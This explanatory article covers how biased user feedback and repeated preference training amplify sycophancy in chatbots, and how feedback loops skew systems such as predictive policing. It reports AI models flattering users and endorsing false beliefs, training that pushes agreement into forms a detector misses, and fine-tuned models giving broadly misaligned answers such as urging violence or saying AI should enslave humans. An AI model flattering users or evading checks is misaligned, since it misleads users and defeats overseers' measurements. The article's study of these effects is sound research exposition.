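# Biased feedback and skewed preferences in AI systems that keep learning

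## What is a learned preference, and when is feedback biased?

In incremental learning, a machine learning model is updated repeatedly as new data arrives. Recommender systems work this way, and so do many commercial chatbots, though more slowly. After release, the developer gathers signals from users or from the world and uses them to change the model. Any such signal is feedback, whether it is a star rating, a click, a correction typed into a chat or the news that a borrower has repaid a loan. The main reason to learn from users is that they notice failures that no test written in advance would catch. But feedback can lean consistently in one direction, and a system that learns from it may come to favour the wrong things. The system's outputs also affect the data it learns from next (a feedback loop), so later training can strengthen the error instead of removing it.

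### One update of a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly detailed public account of an update cycle. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

The cycle begins when ChatGPT shows an answer and a few users react to it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) lists the ways users could react in May 2023: they could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write a comment after clicking either one, and, if they had asked for a second attempt, say whether it was better, worse or the same. OpenAI turns reactions into reward signals, which are numbers that rate a response. Other reward signals cover whether the response is correct, safe and consistent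 with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

Training starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives this model a prompt, lets it write responses, rates them with the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model in this role a policy. For every prompt $x$, it gives each possible response $y$ a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$.

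Before release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through fixed test sets and safety evaluations, and experienced staff spend time talking to it. A small number of users then receive the new version in an A/B test, a live comparison with the old one, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. If the results are good, OpenAI releases the new version to everyone, and users start reacting to its answers. OpenAI therefore uses user approval both to train models and to decide whether to release them. If the ratings are biased in the same way at both stages, a model can do well in the A/B test because it has learned that bias.

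### How often systems learn

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Other systems learn much faster, and some do not learn at all after release.

Updating after every example suits small models, because each update changes only a few numbers and takes very little computation. Systems that predict clicks on advertisements and mail filters that adjust whenever the owner marks a message as spam can work like this. Bandit algorithms also work this way. They try several options, such as different headlines, and shift traffic towards whichever does best.

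Large language models seldom learn this way. One rating carries little information about how to adjust billions of parameters, so developers collect feedback in batches and retrain. Retraining can be frequent, as it is at Cursor, the code editor company. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives 1.5 to 2 hours for one round of training the autocomplete model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports new versions of the coding agent as often as every five hours. The autocomplete team describes its approach as unusual, saying that most other providers train on fixed datasets or labels from paid raters and release a named model every few months.

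When someone downloads a model and runs it unchanged, users' reactions never affect its parameters. But if the developer trains the successor on conversations with the current model, there is still a feedback loop, even if it takes six months to complete.

### How comparisons become scores

Reinforcement learning needs a rating for every response the model writes in training, far more than people could supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments, and use its scores as the ratings. The reward model usually learns from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

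Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard method (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). The reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

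During training, the program takes a recorded comparison, uses the reward model's current scores to compute the probability of the rater's choice, and adjusts the model to raise that probability. Unlikely choices cause large adjustments, and predictable ones cause almost none. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer the first response to the second, the two scores end up about one point apart. The reward model then scores responses that nobody has compared, based on whichever features of the text were associated with being chosen. Because the formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones, these features ideally include correctness but may also include length, tone or agreement with the user.

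### What "preference" and "value" mean

A learned preference is a stable tendency, acquired in training, to choose some kinds of output or action over others. It is measured by how often the model makes each choice. Suppose a tester gives a chatbot 1,000 prompts in which the user states a false belief, and the chatbot endorses the belief 200 times before an update and 300 times after it. Its preference for agreement has grown, whatever the cause. The word "preference" does not imply that the model has feelings or experiences wanting anything. It also does not imply that a rule such as "agree with the user" exists in readable form inside the model, or that the tendency will hold on prompts unlike those in the test.

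In reinforcement learning, "value" is a technical term for the total reward that a policy can expect from a given situation onwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in its ordinary sense, for people's deeper guiding principles, which shape judgments across many situations, unlike shallow preferences, which operate only in specific instances. Someone who speaks of a chatbot's values usually means its broadest learned preferences, which appear across many kinds of prompt.

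A click records one person's reaction to one answer at one moment, but the developer generally hopes to teach something more lasting. Skew is the gap between the preferences a system has learned and those its developers meant the feedback to teach. To measure it, someone first has to state what the intended preferences are.

### Random error and systematic bias

Feedback can be wrong systematically or at random. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) define bias as an effect that systematically distorts a result. Random errors may distort individual results but balance out on average.

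Suppose 10,000 people vote on two answers to a medical question, one accurate and one that flatters the user's mistaken theory. Everyone tries to pick the accurate answer, but 30% vote wrongly, through haste or a slip of the finger, independently of one another. The accurate answer gets about 7,000 votes. Chance would move that total by more than 90 votes in only about one repetition out of twenty, so the flattering answer has no realistic chance of winning. A reward model fitted to these votes still scores the accurate answer higher, by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points, though the lead is smaller than it would be if nobody had voted wrongly.

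Now suppose that nobody's finger slips but that the voters share a mild taste for flattery, strong enough that 60% prefer the flattering answer. The accurate answer gets about 4,000 votes, and the reward model places it 0.41 points behind. More votes make matters worse, in a sense. With 100 voters the accurate answer still has about a 2% chance of winning by luck, and with 10,000 it has none to speak of. In general, if $b$ is the constant lean and $s$ the spread of individual ratings, the average of $n$ independent ratings has an expected squared error of

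$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

and extra data shrink only the second term.

Real feedback mixes the two. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users were much more lenient in explicit ratings of chatbots than in interviews about the same conversations, and the two measures correlated only weakly. Such a bias distorts comparisons between answers only when it favours some types of answer over others, because raising every score equally leaves the differences unchanged.

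### Where bias enters

Bias can come from which people give feedback, what they can see, and what they tend to reward. It can also come from how a product records their reactions, from outcomes nobody observes, and from deliberate manipulation.

Very few users leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google who worked with an internal coding assistant. Of about 36,000 turns of conversation, some 200, or 0.6%, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such a small minority could still be informative if it resembled everyone else, but satisfaction affects who leaves a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose raw ratings implied a quality of 34%, while a statistical correction put it at 83%. Fairly ordinary behaviour could produce this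 gap, since it only requires dissatisfied users to be about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. The 83% is itself an estimate from an earlier publication on the same correction method, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. Morandi and Viswanathan also ran a simulation that treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, but they had built the selective rating into the simulation themselves.

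Feedback can lean positive or negative depending on how it is collected. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. They caution that the raters selected themselves and that both very good and very bad conversations may be over-represented. Reactions in the text of a conversation seem to be more often negative. Nam and colleagues classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often end the conversation without comment. A developer who relies on button ratings and one who relies on messages might therefore form opposite impressions of the same product.

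Raters may also differ from other users in background and purpose. Among the 526 ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in 2023, daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs up or down, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample, mostly under 35 and partly recruited from AI forums, does not represent any wider population. Of the 78 non-raters who gave a reason, about a third had not known that they could leave feedback. Background can also affect the ratings people give. In a set of 107,620 comments that *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) draws on, raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most statistically significant effects on toxicity ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts users' purposes in two widely used collections of chats.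 Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, come to test models, while WildChat users brought everyday tasks.

Raters can judge only what they can see. A developer may approve code that runs today but fails on a rare input next month. Nam and colleagues describe users' satisfaction with plausible but subtly incorrect answers as a fundamental problem for any evaluation based on feedback. In the Claude data, conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief from the chatbot had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, but the rate was much lower for those with signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, often with expressions of regret. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because people give lower ratings when they notice the harm.

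Even when people can see everything relevant, they reward qualities that have little to do with accuracy. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists length, confidence, emojis and speed as possible influences on votes. Some of these effects are small. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Agreeableness has caused more trouble. After the update it withdrew, OpenAI concluded that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

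A product's design affects which user reactions are recorded. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products and found that 32 collected feedback on their AI features. These almost always invited complaints and much less often invited praise. Their ready-made complaint categories covered accuracy and tone but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content, so a user who sees a prejudiced answer may tick "not helpful", which doesn't record the prejudice. Data can also be lost after collection. Jackson and colleagues recount that Cursor at first discarded examples in which its coding agent had issued an invalid command, so the agent was not penalized for those failures.

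Feedback data can't include outcomes that never occurred. When a bank rejects a loan applicant, it doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid, so its data can't show whether the rejection was a mistake. Chatbot ratings are incomplete in the same way, because a thumbs-up on one answer doesn't show how the user would have rated a different one.

Deliberate manipulation takes little effort where honest feedback is scarce. At the rates in the Google study, fifty accounts casting four votes each would match the number of genuine ratings that 372 developers gave in nine weeks. A seller could pay people to approve every answer from a shopping assistant that recommends the seller's products and to reject those that recommend a competitor's.

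Despite these faults, user feedback can give models information they lack. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers, with and without the complaint. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. An AI judge scored the revisions and agreed only weakly with human checkers on these real conversations, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures. An experiment with planted errors, where the judge and the checkers agreed well, found an effect in the same direction.

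Even a genuine complaint can be unsuitable for training a model that many people share. An AI classifier in the same study classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applicable to everyone who might ask the same question. Others were matters of personal taste, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't remove the bias either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong judge model which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases when the larger model had written the revisions, and in 54% when the smaller one had.

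## How does a small bias in ratings grow into a large one in behaviour?

In the medical question example, a 60% majority for the flattering answer put it only about 0.41 points ahead. But training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and the next round can push it further. A chatbot that begins by agreeing with three in ten mistaken users can end up agreeing with nearly all of them. Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this happens. They wrote about sycophancy, but their central result holds for any trait a tester can recognise in a response.

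### From scores to behaviour

A policy trained for high scores alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt $x$, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

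The first term is the average score of the responses. In the second, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy at the start of training, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large $\beta$ makes movement cheap, so $\beta$ expresses the optimisation pressure. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

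Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of $\beta$ times its score, then divided by $Z_x(\beta)$ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 1$, if one response scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. Real training only approximates this formula, because it runs for a limited time on a model of limited size.

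Now let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has some unwanted trait, such as endorsing the user's false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the frequency of the trait by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

The covariance is positive, and the trait becomes more common, exactly when responses with the trait tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$ among those the starting policy already writes. The trait doesn't have to be the reason for the high scores. If agreeing responses also tend to be warmer, and raters like warmth, both warmth and agreement become more common.

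Under weak pressure the condition becomes simpler, because $e^{\beta r}$ is then close to $1 + \beta r$. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's responses have the trait, the change is roughly

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\, \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the average score of responses with the trait minus the average score of those without it. A positive gap makes the trait more common, and a negative gap makes it rarer.

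### Where the gap comes from

The gap in scores between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user comes from mixed pairs, in which a rater chooses between one of each. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, can show which is better written, but not whether agreeing answers as a group deserve higher scores than corrections.

Let $P$ be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in one such pair. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a score difference of $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, the log-odds. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, weighted by how often the starting policy writes each answer.

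That average can be negative even when agreement wins most of the comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are harmlessly wrong, and raters choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth would injure anyone who followed it, and raters choose it 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed comparisons. But the harmless answers add $0.9 \times 0.405 = 0.365$ to the average and the dangerous one subtracts $0.1 \times 4.595 = 0.460$, so the gap is about −0.09. It is negative because raters reject the dangerous answer far more consistently than they favour the harmless ones.

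This protects less than it seems to. With these scores in the full formula, agreement falls only when $\beta$ is below about 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, because training has almost eliminated the dangerous answers, and the wrong but harmless answers still score higher than the corrections.

Some raters may favour agreement because they find an affirming answer kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. Others may share the misconception and pick the answer they think is true. If the second explanation matters much, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the person who holds the mistaken belief is then also the judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent labellers. The conjecture matters for incremental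 learning because a thumbs-up in a chat window nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

Independent labellers might share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many paid raters' choices in the same direction. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

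The bias is towards agreeing with the user, whichever side the user takes. A reward model trained on data from equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users can still learn to favour agreement with both, so balancing opinions in the data does not remove this bias.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, raters choose the agreeing answer over the correct one 60% of the time, so the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. All agreeing answers get the same reward, as do all correct ones. The model starts by agreeing with 30% of users who state a false belief, and $\beta$ is 1.

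The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, or 0.429. Training multiplies them by $e^{0.405} = 1.5$, which gives 0.643, or a 39% chance of agreement. The weak-pressure formula gives an increase of $1 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.405 = 0.085$, for nearly the same new rate of 38.5%.

Shapira and colleagues analyse a single round of training. Incremental learning has several, and the result depends on where each one starts. If the developer retrains the original model each time on new ratings with the same bias, agreement stays at 39%. If each round starts from the policy produced by the previous one, the odds of agreement grow by half each time. Agreement then reaches 49% after two rounds, 76% after five and 96% after ten.

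The raters' preference for agreement stayed constant, but the policy used as the reference point changed each round. Because the penalty for moving away from that policy applies only within a round, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ end in the same place as one round at $\beta = 10$. A developer who looked at each update separately would see ten small steps. Real raters' preferences might change over that many rounds, and people who tire of a fawning chatbot could start rating it lower.

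### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user showed a mistaken view, either by suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging the model's first answer and asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they gave the same model different instructions to generate 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then compared the average scores of the two sets.

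Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Truthful answers therefore scored higher on most prompts, which is better than the worked example assumes, but on a large minority, training would teach the model to agree with the user rather than tell the truth.

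The two sets of answers may have differed in more than agreement. A model told to support the user tends to sound encouraging and confident, and a reward model may score that tone highly whatever the content. The experiment did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for style. Companies also often use much larger reward models than the ones tested.

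To test whether the gaps affect behaviour, the researchers used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a program draws $N$ answers from a model, scores them all and keeps the top one. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for high scores. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. A separate model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

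The selection test is not fully independent, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It still shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to the answers another model writes without such instructions. It also shows why selection can have a large effect, since best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking and a tiny lead can matter as much as a large one. In the worked example, the program would keep an agreeing answer whenever at least one draw agreed, so four draws would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 76%.

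### When agreement does not grow

The simplest case is a negative gap. If raters reliably reward accuracy, the same mathematics makes agreement rarer with every round.

A model that almost never agrees with false claims is also fairly safe, since $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero and one round of training changes its behaviour little. Repeated rounds weaken this protection. With the lean of the worked example, a model that starts at 0.1% agreement reaches 0.15% after one round and about 5.5% after ten.

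Strong pressure can reverse the direction that the average scores suggest, because the exponential weights the highest-scoring answers most heavily. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If agreeing answers start at 30% of the total, their share rises to 31% at $\beta = 0.2$ but falls to 25% at $\beta = 0.5$, because the few high-scoring corrections gain so much weight. A team that measures only the average gap could therefore predict the wrong direction.

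A bias in ratings may also fail to carry over to the reward model's scores. Raters as a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 lower. Small errors in fit do not cause this reversal. If every choice probability lies between 10% and 90%, a lean of 0.405 towards agreement guarantees that agreement still scores higher, as long as the reward model's predicted percentages are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

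### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

If agreement scores too high, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy that stays as close as possible to the normally trained one without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training reaches it when agreeing answers to such prompts lose

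$$\lambda^\star(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_\beta^1(x)}{m_\beta^0(x)}\right\}$$

points. Here $m_\beta^1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_\beta^0$ the average among the others. In the worked example the ratio is 1.5 and $\beta$ is 1, so the penalty is 0.405. It cancels the lead exactly, the odds no longer change, and agreement stays at 30%.

The penalty doesn't reduce the 30%, because it only prevents agreement from rising relative to the policy at the start of the round. A developer who introduced it after five bad rounds would therefore hold agreement at 76%. Returning to 30% in one further round would take a penalty of about 2.43 points, six times as large.

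Recognising agreement is harder. The penalty should apply only when the user's belief is false, or the model would learn to contradict people who are right. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse a belief by leaving something out. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and training pushes the model towards the responses the detector misses. The table continues the worked example with a detector that misses the same fifth of agreeing answers in every round.

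| Rounds | No penalty | Penalty, perfect detector | Penalty, detector that misses a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 30% | 32% |
| 5 | 76% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 | 96% | 30% | 84% |

After ten rounds, nearly all the agreement is of a kind the detector can't pick up. Its readings would look excellent, because detected agreement would have fallen from 24% of all answers to about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of what a model gains from preference training than a cruder one would.

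### Does preference training really cause the increase?

The theorems describe what happens if agreeing with the user earns higher scores. They don't establish how much of the sycophancy in actual chatbots arises this way, and two studies of open models reached rather different conclusions about that.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Models that had only learned to imitate example responses already had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training. On this evidence, a developer who corrected only the ratings would leave most of the sycophancy in place.

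Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a large effect in OLMo 3, one of the same three models. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, then pushed back. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it. Yang and colleagues had measured increases of only 2 to 4 points at this stage, but on tests where the model already scored between 60% and 84%. One of those tests also pushed back on correct answers, in mathematics and medicine, and the rate there rose by only 3.3 points, from 60.5%. The studies therefore differ even on how much more preference training makes a model give way on facts, though their methods may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals that ended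 with citations, whereas Blank and colleagues used one short challenge. A model that already gives way most of the time also has less room to get worse.

The increase in sycophancy in OLMo 3 is more surprising, because its training data did not favour agreement with the user. The data consisted of pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Blank and colleagues had an AI judge check them for agreement with the user, and it found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. According to Shapira and colleagues' account, such data should, if anything, make a model less sycophantic.

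The bias seems to grow because of which models wrote the responses. In about half the pairs, a large model had written every chosen response and a very small model every rejected one. When users pushed back, the large model gave way 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones. Across 15 pairs of response-writing models, the ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. The trained model had evidently picked up a tendency of the model whose responses were chosen, even though it was not visible in any single response. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help.

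This is consistent with the covariance theorem, which takes the scores as given, but it shows a limit of the preceding step, in which Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model learns the raters' preferences on every prompt separately. A real model generalises from prompts it has seen to prompts it hasn't, so a reward gap can appear on questions where raters showed no bias. A developer who checks the comparisons for flattery and finds none therefore can't conclude that training on them is safe.

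Neither study settles the question for live feedback. The preference labels in OLMo 3 came from a rule of thumb and an AI judge, not from users. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the example data came from leading commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy they attribute to imitation may therefore come from the ratings used to train those models.

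### Spread to unrelated behaviour

In the cases so far, the trait that grew was one that the raters, or the writers they favoured, already had. Faulty training can also change behaviour that the training data did not cover.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when the researchers asked it open questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were what they call misaligned, such as recommending violence, giving illegal advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers named this effect emergent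 misalignment.

In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Faulty code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. They suggest that it depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, because a helper who gives people flawed code they didn't ask for is careless or hostile. They also review work consistent with this explanation, in which researchers found that training on insecure code strengthens certain internal features, including one described as a toxic persona. These features then become active on unrelated questions.

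Several groups have produced the effect with other data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtly harmful legal advice, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Training on examples of reward hacking can also cause it. This case is closest to incremental learning, since a system that updates on a flawed reward may discover reward hacks by itself.

There are also reasons to expect less spread from ordinary feedback. Betley and colleagues trained on fixed datasets made up entirely of faulty examples. In one experiment they review, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code, and a little further training on good examples notably reduced it. Mildly biased ratings still leave many sound examples in the data.

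The effect varies enormously between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Size made no clear difference, although Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in more capable models. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen may have changed so little because the training method reached too little of its unusual architecture.

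The amount of misalignment measured also depends on the questions asked. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the questions Betley and colleagues used, but a shift of 0.18 on a separate discrimination test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal state on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly it will answer afterwards.

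Results conflict on whether learning to be sycophantic makes a model worse in other respects, which is the most relevant question for biased ratings. Domingues and colleagues trained their models on a sycophancy dataset and measured an average shift of 0.33, nearly twice the figure for discrimination after the insecure code. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on two sets of sycophantic responses, one about politics and one about language research, raised other measures of misalignment by less than five percentage points. Agreeing with someone's politics is a milder fault than endorsing a dangerous mistake, which may account for part of the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and tests. A team that finds growing sycophancy in its own system can't assume that other behaviour is unaffected and has to test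 it directly.

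## What happens when a system's decisions determine its own data?

A skew can grow even when nobody's judgment is biased and every record is accurate. Many systems learn only from the outcomes of their own past decisions. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, an employer sees job performance only from people it hired, and police patrols find crime only on the streets they visit. If those records guide the next decision, an early imbalance can persist or grow. Predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to suggest where to send patrols, is the standard example because a very small model can reproduce the problem.

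### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied PredPol, then the best-known predictive policing product. Their model has one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the areas' shares of recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime there, it is added to the record and changes the next day's probabilities. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at each area's true rate, so no record is false. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of actual crime.

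This process is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn, with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is therefore both the current estimate of where crime happens and the odds of patrolling each area the next day.

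Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The share of red balls eventually settles, but on a value that has nothing to do with crime. If the urn starts with $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution:

$$x_\infty \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$$

The final share averages the starting share, $n_A/(n_A+n_B)$, and varies less as the starting numbers grow. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 609 red and 379 black balls, luck matters much less, and area A's share will almost certainly stay within a few points of 62%. A large archive therefore mostly locks in whatever imbalance it already had, so it doesn't protect against the problem. If the officer had instead tossed a fair coin every morning, the records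 would have approached an even split.

Now suppose that a visit finds crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. The probability that the next ball added is red is

$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the current numbers of balls. Area B's slight advantage multiplies its existing share, rather like a slightly higher rate of compound interest. Ensign and colleagues prove that area B's share then tends to 100% with probability 1. The true rates would justify sending it about 52% of the patrols.

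The theorem describes the limit, which can take an extremely long time to approach. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would need about three trillion balls before 90% of them were black. The drift keeps slowing because each new record is a smaller fraction of a growing archive. Over any realistic period, the starting data and early luck would matter more than the difference between 10% and 11%. Systems that discard old records can drift much faster because their archives stay small. PredPol, for example, trained on a limited window of recent data.

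### The Oakland test

Ensign and colleagues tried the model on realistic numbers, using data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The two areas with the most police records had 609 and 379 past incidents, and a third area, picked at random, had 7. Based on a national health survey, the three areas had an estimated 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day, respectively. The third area thus had nearly two-thirds as much estimated drug use as the first, but hardly any police records.

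The past incidents supplied the starting balls, and the estimated drug use served as the true crime rate. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing in every round, to imitate a limited training window. The researchers first compared the two most heavily recorded areas. Based on the true rates, the first area should receive 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged to sending 100% of them there. It did the same when the researchers paired the first area with the randomly chosen one, where the right share was 61.0%.

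Real police forces also learn about crime from residents, who can report it in areas that no patrol visited. When Ensign and colleagues gave these reports the same weight as patrols' discoveries, the error shrank but did not disappear. Under their formula for the urn, which leaves out the disappearing balls, the first area's final share is about 60% instead of 56.7%. If reports carried only a tenth of the weight, the share would be 78%.

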